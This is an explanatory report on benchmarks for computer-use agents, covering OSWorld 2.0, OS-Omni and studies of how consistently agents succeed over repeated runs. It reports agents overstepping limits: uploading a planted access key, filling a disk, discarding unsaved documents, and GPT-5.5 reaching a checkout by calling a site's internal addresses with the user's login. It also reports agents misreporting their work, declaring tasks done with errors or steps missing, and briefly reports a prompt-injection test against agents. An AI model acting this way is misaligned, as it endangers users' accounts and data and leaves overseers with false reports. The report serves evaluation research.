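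In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to mislead an agent succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review succeeded 5.83% of the time. The test did not include the safeguards built into either company's browser extension. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4% could have produced no successes. At that rate, an email that reached 1,000 agents would mislead about four.

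## OSWorld 2.0: where long computer tasks fail

By mid-2026 the standard test of computer-use agents had become too easy. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, which is a higher share than people had completed in the original. But the median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than one or two programs. In June 2026 XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld 2.0, whose median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of the tasks in this version.

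### Longer tasks on a computer that changes

*OSWorld 2.0* consists of 108 tasks, such as applying for a visa document, filling in purchase orders or rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. A long task qualified only if its steps depended on each other. For example, an agent might read a rule in a policy document and need it to fill in a form hundreds of steps later. Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 steps per task on average, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld.

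The lab built and hosts 31 websites for the benchmark. MailHub replaces Gmail, TeamChat replaces Slack and VaultBank replaces an online bank. The sites have new names so that an agent that has closed a tab doesn't go to the real Gmail by mistake.

In ten tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. Six tasks lack something the agent needs or contain an error, and the agent has to ask a simulated user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays this user and knows only what the task's designers specified.

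Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, which the agent may meet in any order. Code checks most of them. An AI judge decides the few that code cannot, such as whether an email suits its context, and these make up 11.5% of the total score.

The lab looked for two kinds of scoring error. The scoring program can give an agent points for a task it didn't do correctly. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route and the program checks only the stops, an agent can earn points with a driving route. A strict program can also fail correct work over a harmless difference in format. To find these errors, the lab had two people solve each task independently and several agents attempt it.

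Some scoring errors remained. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 handled the application correctly but lost points because of how the scoring program standardised its answers. GPT-5.5 passed a task built on Chrome's dinosaur game by injecting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. In a later analysis, GPT-5.5 labelled the attempts and people verified the labels. About 40% of each model's attempts were labelled as having a possible mismatch between the task and what the scoring system recorded. That label also covers expired sessions and resets, so the share of wrong scores could be much lower. Still, a person would probably have accepted some of the work that was scored as incomplete.

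### An expense claim in 493 steps

*OSWorld 2.0* describes one agent's attempt at a task in which a researcher wants to claim expenses for attending NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference, and giving a talk at Stanford. The receipts are in the researcher's email, the charges are in the bank account, and the rules are in a document that is already open.

| Step | What the agent did | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
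| 1–9 | Read the policy and found the account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare | The agent forgets a code or rule before it reaches the form, almost 300 steps later |
| 10–102 | Went through emails about the conference fee, the flights and two Airbnb stays | It copies the wrong amount: one receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99 |
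| 139 | Opened an earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre | It guesses them, because they appear nowhere else |
| 249 | Compared four travel charges at the bank with the receipts | It skips the comparison, or sees a difference and carries on |
| 274 | Wrote a script that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents | It leaves out an image |
| 290 | Started the new claim, choosing a template and Hong Kong dollars as the currency | It picks a template without the expense types it needs |
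| 492 | Submitted the claim with five expense lines, three attachments and an approver | It submits without checking the whole claim against the policy |

A new email can also arrive during the work and change what the researcher should claim. The evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user before submitting.

The agent submitted the claim but made mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. It got a partial score of 0.76, but under binary completion the attempt counts as a failure.

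Whether 0.76 is good depends on when a person sees the claim. If the agent had stopped with a draft, the researcher could have corrected the location and added the images, and the agent would have done most of the work. But the agent had already sent the claim to the approver. The finance office would return it if it noticed the mistakes, and otherwise might pay the wrong amount.

### The first results

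The table shows the results with a limit of 500 steps. The last column divides the average cost of an attempt by the completion rate to give the cost per completed task, including failed attempts.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
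| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | $52 |

A person who costs $50 an hour would do a 1.6-hour task for $80, so at June prices most of these agents were more expensive than people. MiniMax M3's low figure in the last column leaves out the work of finding the one good result in about 22 attempts, which could easily cost more than the attempts themselves.

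GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks and used about four times as many output tokens. Opus 4.8 used about 50% more tokens than Opus 4.7, and its completion rate was only 2.4 percentage points higher.

Raising the step limit helped only some models. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, rose from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13.0% at 300, but only to 13.9% at 500. GPT-5.5 ran out of steps or time in just one of its 108 attempts. In 83% of attempts, it stopped too soon, declaring the task done or simply stopping while important work or checks remained. Opus 4.7 did the same in 80% of attempts.

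### How much of the difficulty is length

Completion rates fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and 5% of those between 137 and 163 minutes. It completed none of the 17 tasks that take more than 163 minutes, and neither did Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M3.

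Seventeen tasks are too few to show that such work is impossible. A model that completes none of 17 could still have a true success rate of up to about 20%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The zero also doesn't cover Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, because the lab didn't break down its results by length. The times are also estimates. Two annotators each chose a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the lab combined the midpoints.

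Errors that multiply over many steps explain part of the decline, but not why agents also struggled with short tasks. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. A task counted as easy if the average partial score across five models was above 0.7, and hard if it was below 0.3.

In a hotel booking task, for example, an advertisement keeps moving across the results page, and the agent has to close it to continue. A person does this without thinking, but by the time the agent clicks, the close button has moved from where the screenshot showed it. The delay comes from having to look at a screenshot before acting, so better reasoning doesn't help.

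Video tasks cause a similar problem because agents see a video as a handful of still frames. One user who was afraid of spiders asked an agent to black out every spider in a 19-second game recording. The agent chose a suitable program, inspected sample frames and tried to cover the spiders with 14 timed rectangles. But about eight and a half seconds in, the rectangle was on the right while the spider was on the left. A person would have noticed this by watching the finished clip once, but an agent that samples frames can notice it only if one of those frames shows the error.

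### Lost rules, missed messages and skipped checks

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents failed mainly because they lost track of what the task required, and seldom because they could not click or write code. They forgot a file format or naming rule from the instruction, or found a fact early on and no longer had it when they needed it. Many kept such facts only in their reasoning, which the system compresses as it gets longer.

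Several of these failures occur in the purchase-order task. An accountant asks the agent to fill in a form according to rules a manager posted in TeamChat. While the agent works, the manager allows an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice each message, work out which entries are now wrong and correct them.

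The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's on-screen interface and kept the form intact, but missed a late approval for a colleague's Salesforce purchase. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between code and the screen. Working through code is faster, but it can bypass protections that apply when someone uses the program's interface.

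The lab lists missed messages among the agents' main weaknesses, but its figures support this only weakly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks in which messages arrive, a higher rate than their overall rate. Their partial scores on these tasks were slightly below their averages. Because there are only ten such tasks, the case studies are better evidence than the scores. They show that agents miss messages, but not how much this lowers their performance.

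Guessing is easier to see in the visa task. The applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway, while Opus 4.7 asked the user for a new certificate. In the run the lab illustrates, it then questioned the replacement too, because the file was in a hidden folder under a random name and had the same account number and dates as the original. Without that second check, it might have submitted a forged document.

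Agents also spent little effort checking for and fixing their own mistakes. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's activity, and verification about 10%. These shares were low even though the final result was wrong in some detail in more than 80% of attempts, so the agents must have missed most of their errors or left them alone. The agent filing the expense claim, for example, had read the policy and checked the bank charges but still submitted the claim with errors.

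An agent would forget fewer rules if it kept a list of the requirements outside its reasoning, and it would catch some of the wrong details if it checked its work against that list at the end. Neither step would help with the moving advertisement, where the agent needs to see the screen continuously or act faster.

### A leaked key and a full disk

On some tasks, the lab separately checked for harmful side effects, such as leaked passwords, damaged documents and weakened security settings. These checks do not affect the main score, so a task can count as complete even if the agent did something the user would never have allowed.

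In one task, a user asked for a healthcare project to be finished and uploaded to GitLab, a site for sharing code. The lab had planted a fake access key in the project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a file of credentials at step 36 and called it "not relevant". At step 56 it read the program that contained the key. It then uploaded the program with the key still in it and received the full score of 1.0. If the key had been real, anyone who could read the repository could have used the account it belonged to.

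In an audio task, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free disk space and downloaded 372 megabytes of files, which left the disk full. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, had trouble with a slide presentation and repeatedly force-closed every LibreOffice window. When LibreOffice offered to recover the documents that had been open, the agent declined and then confirmed its choice. Any unsaved work in those documents would have been lost.

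GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in a third of their 216 attempts and read hidden data from applications in 14%. Most of Opus 4.7's bypasses changed the system's set-up. These figures may include acceptable behaviour, because developers often want agents to use code, and reading a page's data with a script may do no harm.

The hotel booking is a clearer case. After failing to close the moving advertisement, GPT-5.5 searched the site's code for internal addresses and sent requests to them with the user's login. It reached the checkout page and scored 1.0. It left the personal details for the user to enter, as the user had asked. But sites often enforce rules through their buttons that they don't enforce at their internal addresses, so a request sent this way could skip a warning or confirmation the user was meant to see.

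### Scores since June

Models have improved quickly since the first results. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. Its binary completion rate was 44.3% and its partial score was 77.7%. The leaderboard had no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Companies also publish their own results, often using different tasks or settings. Several of the figures below come from Steel.dev, a website that records how each result was obtained.

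| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Tasks and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, run by XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Sai, from the start-up Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | Run by Simular |
| Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta | 39.3% | 69.6% | Leaderboard; Meta's own run on the August release gave 32.0% and 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Leaderboard, highest effort |
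| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Run by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading |
| Gemini 4 Argon | — | 69.2% | August release, offline tasks, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | — | 89.3% | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks |

The offline tasks are those that work without internet access. The August release changed some tasks and their grading, and XLANG Lab advises comparing scores only within one release. The 89.3% in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is from OSWorld 2.1, a still newer release, so it can't be compared with the 77.7% for Opus 5.

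Scores vary widely even for a single model. Opus 5 has a second entry on the leaderboard with the same listed settings, at 31.4% binary and 68.3% partial. OpenAI lists it at 70.2% partial on the offline tasks, and Anthropic first reported 70.6%. A later Anthropic table, reproduced by the website Tabbit, has 75.4% partial and 39.6% binary. The leading figure of 44.33% can't be a share of 108 tasks, since 47 tasks would be 43.5% and 48 would be 44.4%. That entry must cover fewer tasks or average several runs. When different companies measure two models, a five-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

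OpenAI's comparison of models on one set of tasks is more informative. GPT-6 Astra's partial score was 72.6%, Opus 5's was 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 65.7%. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, both less than the median person.

Confusing the two kinds of score leads to large errors. Sai scored 73% but completed only 28% of the tasks, with something missing or wrong in the rest. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) called the 73% a success rate and concluded that agents could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human intervention. Simular reported a cost of $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task, far below the $351 for Opus 4.8 in June.

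Epoch AI, a research group, charts the share of tasks that agents fully complete, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better. The choice affects the ranking, since Muse Spark 1.3 completed more tasks than Sai but had a lower partial score.

The two scores together show how close an agent came on the tasks it did not finish. If B is binary completion and S is the partial score, both as fractions, the average score on unfinished tasks is

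(S − B) / (1 − B).

This was about 43% for Opus 4.8 in June and 60% for Opus 5 on the leaderboard. Opus 5 completed more tasks and got further with the rest, although the differences in releases and settings may explain some of the gain.

A partial score alone leaves the completion rate very uncertain. A partial score of 89.3% would mean that Fable 5.2 completed about 73% of tasks if it averaged 60% on the ones it didn't finish, but about 47% if it averaged 80% on them. Someone deciding whether to let it file expense claims unsupervised would need to know the completion rate.

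### Phones, Macs and professional software

OSWorld 2.0 runs on Linux, which few people use on their own computers. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Their first release has 48 tasks for each platform and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. To avoid using real accounts, they built 18 applications, including ones for shopping, banking and food delivery.

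OS-Omni's tasks took people an average of 68 steps but only about 200 seconds, so they are closer in length to those in the first OSWorld than to those in OSWorld 2.0. Scoring is strict, so a document that looks right on the screen still fails if the exported file is wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the agents, completing 68.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. Results differed widely between platforms. On Linux, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all did better than people. On macOS the best agent completed 54.2% of the tasks, 25.6 points below people, and on iOS the best completed 41.7%, 33.5 points below. With only 48 tasks per platform, chance could move these scores by ten points or more, but it is unlikely to explain all of the gap on macOS or iOS.

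Shen and colleagues note that adding a calendar entry may be simple in a desktop window but require spinning picker wheels and using an on-screen keyboard on a phone. Training may also matter. Researchers can copy and reset Linux machines freely, whereas macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware, so agents have probably practised much more on Linux. If so, a Linux benchmark score overestimates how well an agent would do on a Mac.

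Agents' Last Exam tests professional work more broadly. Agents may use code, files and other tools, and graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the newer version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The exam versions differ, so the lower scores don't show that the models got worse. The three models on version 1.1 come from different companies and score within one point of each other, which suggests that the remaining difficulty is common to all of them.

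### Whether computer use is solved

Shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the model felt fully human-level at using a computer, according to *奥特曼播客曝猛料*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. XLANG Lab had concluded in June that agents were still far from professional-level computer use. Stronger models have come out since then, but much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

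On short tasks, the evidence favours Altman's view. Agents have passed the human score on the first OSWorld, and the best ones beat people on the Linux part of OS-Omni. These tasks take a few minutes and have a clear result, like many of the errands people would give an agent. The evidence for his view is much weaker on iPhones.

An agent's measured reliability on long tasks depends on what counts as success. Under partial scoring, Astra meets nearly three quarters of the requirements in well under the time a person needs. When only fully completed tasks count, the best agent on the leaderboard still leaves more than half of them unfinished or wrong. The partial score is the better guide for someone who will check and complete the work, provided that the errors are easy to find. Someone who wants to hand over an expense claim without checking it needs to look at the completion rate and the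 checks for side effects instead.

How well people would do on the same long tasks is still unknown. The annotators who tested OSWorld 2.0 solved every task, but they were looking for faults, and XLANG Lab gives no success rate for people making a single attempt. People failed almost a quarter of the much shorter tasks in OS-Omni. In a task lasting an hour and a half, with 27 checkpoints and no partial credit, many office workers would also miss an attachment or a late message. Opus 5's 44.3% should therefore be compared with a human success rate below 100%, possibly well below.

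Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two newest, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. This is evidence against the broadest claims about what AI can do at work, but the tasks test research and judgement as well as software use, so a model could operate every program perfectly and still fall short.

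Testing office workers on OSWorld 2.0 could largely settle how the agents compare with people on long tasks. The workers would attempt each task once, with the same instructions, incoming messages and grading as the agents. If they completed 50% of the tasks, the best agents would already be close to human level on long tasks as well, but if they completed 90%, the agents would still be far below it, even with partial scores near 80%.

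## The same task run again: success once and success every time

In an April 2026 study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5 attempted each OSWorld task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% in all ten runs. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, even though the model and the instruction were the same. The researchers then varied the model's randomness, the look of the screen, the wording of the instructions and the agent's plans to find out what caused the inconsistent results.

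### Counting repeated runs

The 78% is an example of pass@k and the 36% of pass^k, with k = 10. Pass@k comes from research on writing code, where automatic tests can pick out the one program that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for customer service, where every customer with the same request should get the right result. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

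pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. The first formula subtracts the share of choices that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the runs. Only two runs failed, so every choice of three includes a success and pass@3 is 1. In 56 of the choices all three runs succeeded, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. (Cubing the success rate would give 0.51, but this overestimates pass^3 on average when the rate comes from a small number of runs.)

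In the first results from *τ-bench*, GPT-4o correctly handled about 61% of requests to a simulated shop, but it succeeded on all eight attempts at the same request only about 25% of the time (pass^8). The simulated customers worded the same request differently each time, as real customers would.

### Two agents with the same average

Two agents could each succeed in 60% of attempts in different ways. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second solves every task 60% of the time. Pass^3, the chance of solving a task in all three attempts, is 60% for the first agent and 0.6³, or 21.6%, for the second.

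Most users would prefer the first agent for work that they repeat or can't easily check. After a few attempts they know which tasks it can do, and they can do the others themselves. With the second agent, they can't assume that this week's expense claim is correct because last week's was.

The second agent is better when checking is easy and failed attempts do no harm. A programmer who runs it three times and tests each result will get at least one working program 93.6% of the time (its pass@3). A customer moving a lamp delivery can't do this, because each failed attempt may change the order.

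Two current models differ in a similar way. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had seven models attempt each of 100 programming tasks five times. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once and 9 every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. The difference between their average scores was not statistically significant. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5 suits users who can check several attempts, and Astra suits those who need a single attempt to be right.

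The GPT-5 agent in the April study falls between the two imaginary agents. Its average success rate in the main experiments was 57.6%. If it had had that chance of success on every task, it would have solved practically all of them at least once and about 0.4% of them in all ten runs.

### How the study compared settings

Comparing average success rates before and after a change can hide differences on individual tasks, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of the tasks in each of two runs, although 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. To account for this cancelling, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two paired tests, which compare each task's results before and after the change. Their main experiments used three runs per task.

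McNemar's test counts the tasks that an agent solves in all three runs only after a change (gains) and those it solves in all three only before the change (losses). If the change made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. With 30 gains and 10 losses, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. With 110 gains and 90 losses, the net gain is also 20 tasks, but it could easily happen by chance.

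The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also detects smaller changes, such as a task that goes from one success in three runs to two. It ranks the changes by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses.

### Randomness in the model

A language model normally chooses each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model takes the most probable word. Even then, results can differ between runs, because servers process requests in batches and tiny rounding differences can change which word is chosen. *WatchPoint* (2026) found that 113 of 980 coding tasks had different outcomes in two runs at temperature zero.

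Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed this source of variation by using calculations that give the same result whatever the batch. They tested three small open models. In a further setting, each model also wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot and followed it in every run. The table shows pass^3.

| Setting | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
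| Normal randomness | 22.2% | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| No randomness | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| No randomness, fixed plan | 21.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |

Removing randomness helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen. The researchers suggest that some randomness lets an agent adapt when the screen differs slightly from the expected one. Even without randomness, none of the models became fully repeatable. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of attempts but solved only 18.0% of tasks every time. The remaining variation probably came from the computer. For example, a page that loaded more slowly in one run would give the model a different screenshot.

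The fixed plan made up for most of Qwen's loss and made little difference to OpenCUA. Its effect on UI-TARS is unclear. The paper reports a net gain of 14 reliably solved tasks beyond normal randomness, but a rise from 15.2% to 16.9% amounts to only about six of the 361 tasks.

### Wallpaper, instructions and retries

The other experiments used stronger models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table again shows pass^3.

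| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The cosmetic changes were to the wallpaper, icons, cursor size, dock position and time zone. None of them affected how a task could be done, so a person would barely have noticed them. The researchers combined one run on the normal desktop with two on altered ones. Claude became significantly less reliable, with a net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5's smaller drop could be due to chance, and Kimi hardly changed.

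Clearer instructions helped all three models. GPT-5 reliably solved a net 48 more tasks, and Claude a net 22 more. Kimi's net gain of nine was not statistically significant under McNemar's test, but the increase in its per-task success rate was significant under the Wilcoxon test.

In the retry experiments, an agent that failed could continue in the same session up to five times. In one version it learned only that it had failed, while in the other a simulated user explained what was wrong. The explanation helped every model, Kimi the most.

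Without an explanation, GPT-5 reached an average success rate of 64.5%, whereas ten fresh attempts solve about 78% of tasks at least once. Some of the difference arises because the lower figure comes from fewer attempts. An agent that stays in the same session probably also tends to stick to its first interpretation.

In both versions the scoring program detected the failures, which users would have to notice for themselves.

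### Unclear instructions or faulty tests

Clearer instructions improved results, but GPT-5 wrote them after reading the scoring scripts, so they may have told agents how to pass the test instead of what the user wanted.

Some clarified instructions made the task easier. One user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but a faulty script accepted exactly three. The clarified instruction asked for three, and the agent went from succeeding in none of its three runs to succeeding in all three. Another clarification gave the web address of a researcher's profile, so the agent no longer had to search for it.

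The explanations in the retry experiment had the same problem. Claude was asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" and did so, but the script checked how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The simulated user then told Claude it had changed the wrong setting.

The researchers checked for clarifications that changed results drastically, and corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand. Twenty of the clarifications had made the task impossible and five had made it trivial. One instruction was to darken a picture that the user wanted brighter, because the script's name was misleading.

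Other instructions were ambiguous. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could apply to the open document or to all future ones. "Add a note" to a slide could mean a comment or speaker notes. A sensible assistant could choose either meaning, and might choose differently on the next run.

When a script contradicts the instruction, the agent usually fails every time. Correcting the contradiction raises pass^3, even though the agent was already consistent. The average success rate minus pass^3 is a better measure of inconsistency, because it counts only successes on tasks that the agent also failed at least once. In the study's figures, clearer instructions reduced this gap from 12.2 to 10.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude, but Kimi's grew from 15.1 to 17.3. The clearer instructions therefore mostly increased how much the agents could solve, and made two of the three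 somewhat more consistent.

*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, gives some independent support. It estimates that clarifying the goal would raise the success rate by 15.3 percentage points, and clarifying the context by 8.1. These are gains in average success, so they don't show how much of the variation between runs comes from unclear instructions.

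Unclear instructions therefore seem to cause some of the unreliability, but less than one would infer from GPT-5's rise in pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. In a fairer test, people would clarify the instructions without seeing the scripts and then judge the results themselves.

### Plans drawn from earlier runs

In the last experiment, the agents kept the clarified instructions and also received advice based on earlier runs. After several runs of a task, a model compared the successes with the failures and wrote a list of things to do, a list of things to avoid and a step-by-step plan. After another set of runs, it revised the plan. A scoring program identified the successful runs for the model, but a user often would not know which runs had succeeded.

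| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions only | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| With a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| With a revised plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi, although the revision didn't help Kimi any further. Claude did worse with the first plan and mostly recovered with the revised one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that this is because Claude often works through code. The model that wrote the plans received descriptions of changes on the screen, which may not show the effects of code.

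Chance may also have affected the results. The agents received no plan for tasks that they had solved in every earlier run. If the starting score came from those same runs, plans can't explain why Claude stopped solving some of these tasks reliably. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row, and after doing so it will probably do worse in the next three runs. Repeating the runs without any plans would have shown how large the effect of chance was.

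### Repeated runs of current models

Newer models are much more consistent on short tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Its pass@5 (88%) was only four points higher than its pass^5 (84%). Astra resembles the first imaginary agent, which always fails the same tasks. The researchers had first screened out OSWorld tasks that depend on the internet, which probably removed one cause of variation.

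Aggarwal and colleagues also tested how timing affects the agent. Normally two or three seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot. When they cut this to at most 28 milliseconds, Astra solved 40 tasks every time and 45 at least once. Some screenshots were now taken before the program had reacted, for example before the "Save As" window had opened. The difference is only a few tasks, but it supports the idea that the computer's timing makes runs differ even when the model behaves the same way.

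OSWorld tasks are short and clear-cut, and the same model is less dependable on messier work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant when saved listings, emails and bookings contradict each other. The agents used a terminal and other tools, without clicking. Each had three attempts per task at each setting.

| Model | Single attempts that passed | All three attempts passed |
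|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Average of all configurations | 42.9% | 26.5% |

GPT-6 Astra passed at least once in 75.1% of cases, so it was inconsistent in about a quarter of them.

Strict grading explains part of this. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts by all the models chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required source files. An AI judge graded 90 of the 100 tasks and agreed with people on 89.9% of sampled decisions, so it may have graded some equally good attempts differently.

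### Four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k measures only whether an agent succeeds every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) borrows a broader definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | In the lamp example |
|---|---|---|
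| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same | The agent chooses 11 December every time |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults, changed formats and reworded requests | It still succeeds if the customer writes "reschedule my lamp" |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its actual success | It reports low confidence when two orders fit the request |
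| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does | If it makes a mistake, the lamp comes late but the order survives |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide rare but serious harm.

They tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and on *τ-bench*'s airline requests, leaving out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steeply but reliability improved only slightly. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than GPT-6 Astra.

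This finding depends on how the researchers define consistency. If p is the share of runs that succeed, a task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. An agent that goes from always failing a task to always solving it therefore gets the same score. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another solves 66.5% and scores 0.69. Separating consistency from ability helps researchers find out what to fix, but someone deciding whether to hand a task to an agent would learn more from pass^k.

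The robustness results fit the April study's emphasis on instructions. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their usual accuracy when the researchers simulated technical faults. When the researchers reworded requests without changing the meaning, the agents kept between 76% and 96%.

Safety has improved, as the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in the airline tasks.

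Predictability matters most for deciding when an agent should ask for help. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that tasks they rate at 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks can achieve this by reporting 80% for every one, which does not help the user find the failures. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of one success and one failure. The agents had been more confident about the success in 54% to 75% of pairs, depending on the agent, while guessing would give 50%. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low would still report many failed tasks as done.

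## Checking whether the task was done

An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it completed a task. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots, and a program checked the files they had saved. The best agents scored 98%. But in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no shortcoming.

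### How agents come to report success wrongly

Most of these agents probably hadn't detected their mistakes when they reported their results. Misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models Artificial Analysis examined. An agent that misreads a figure in a spreadsheet can enter the wrong total and have no sign that the task is incomplete. Running the task again often doesn't reveal the error. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

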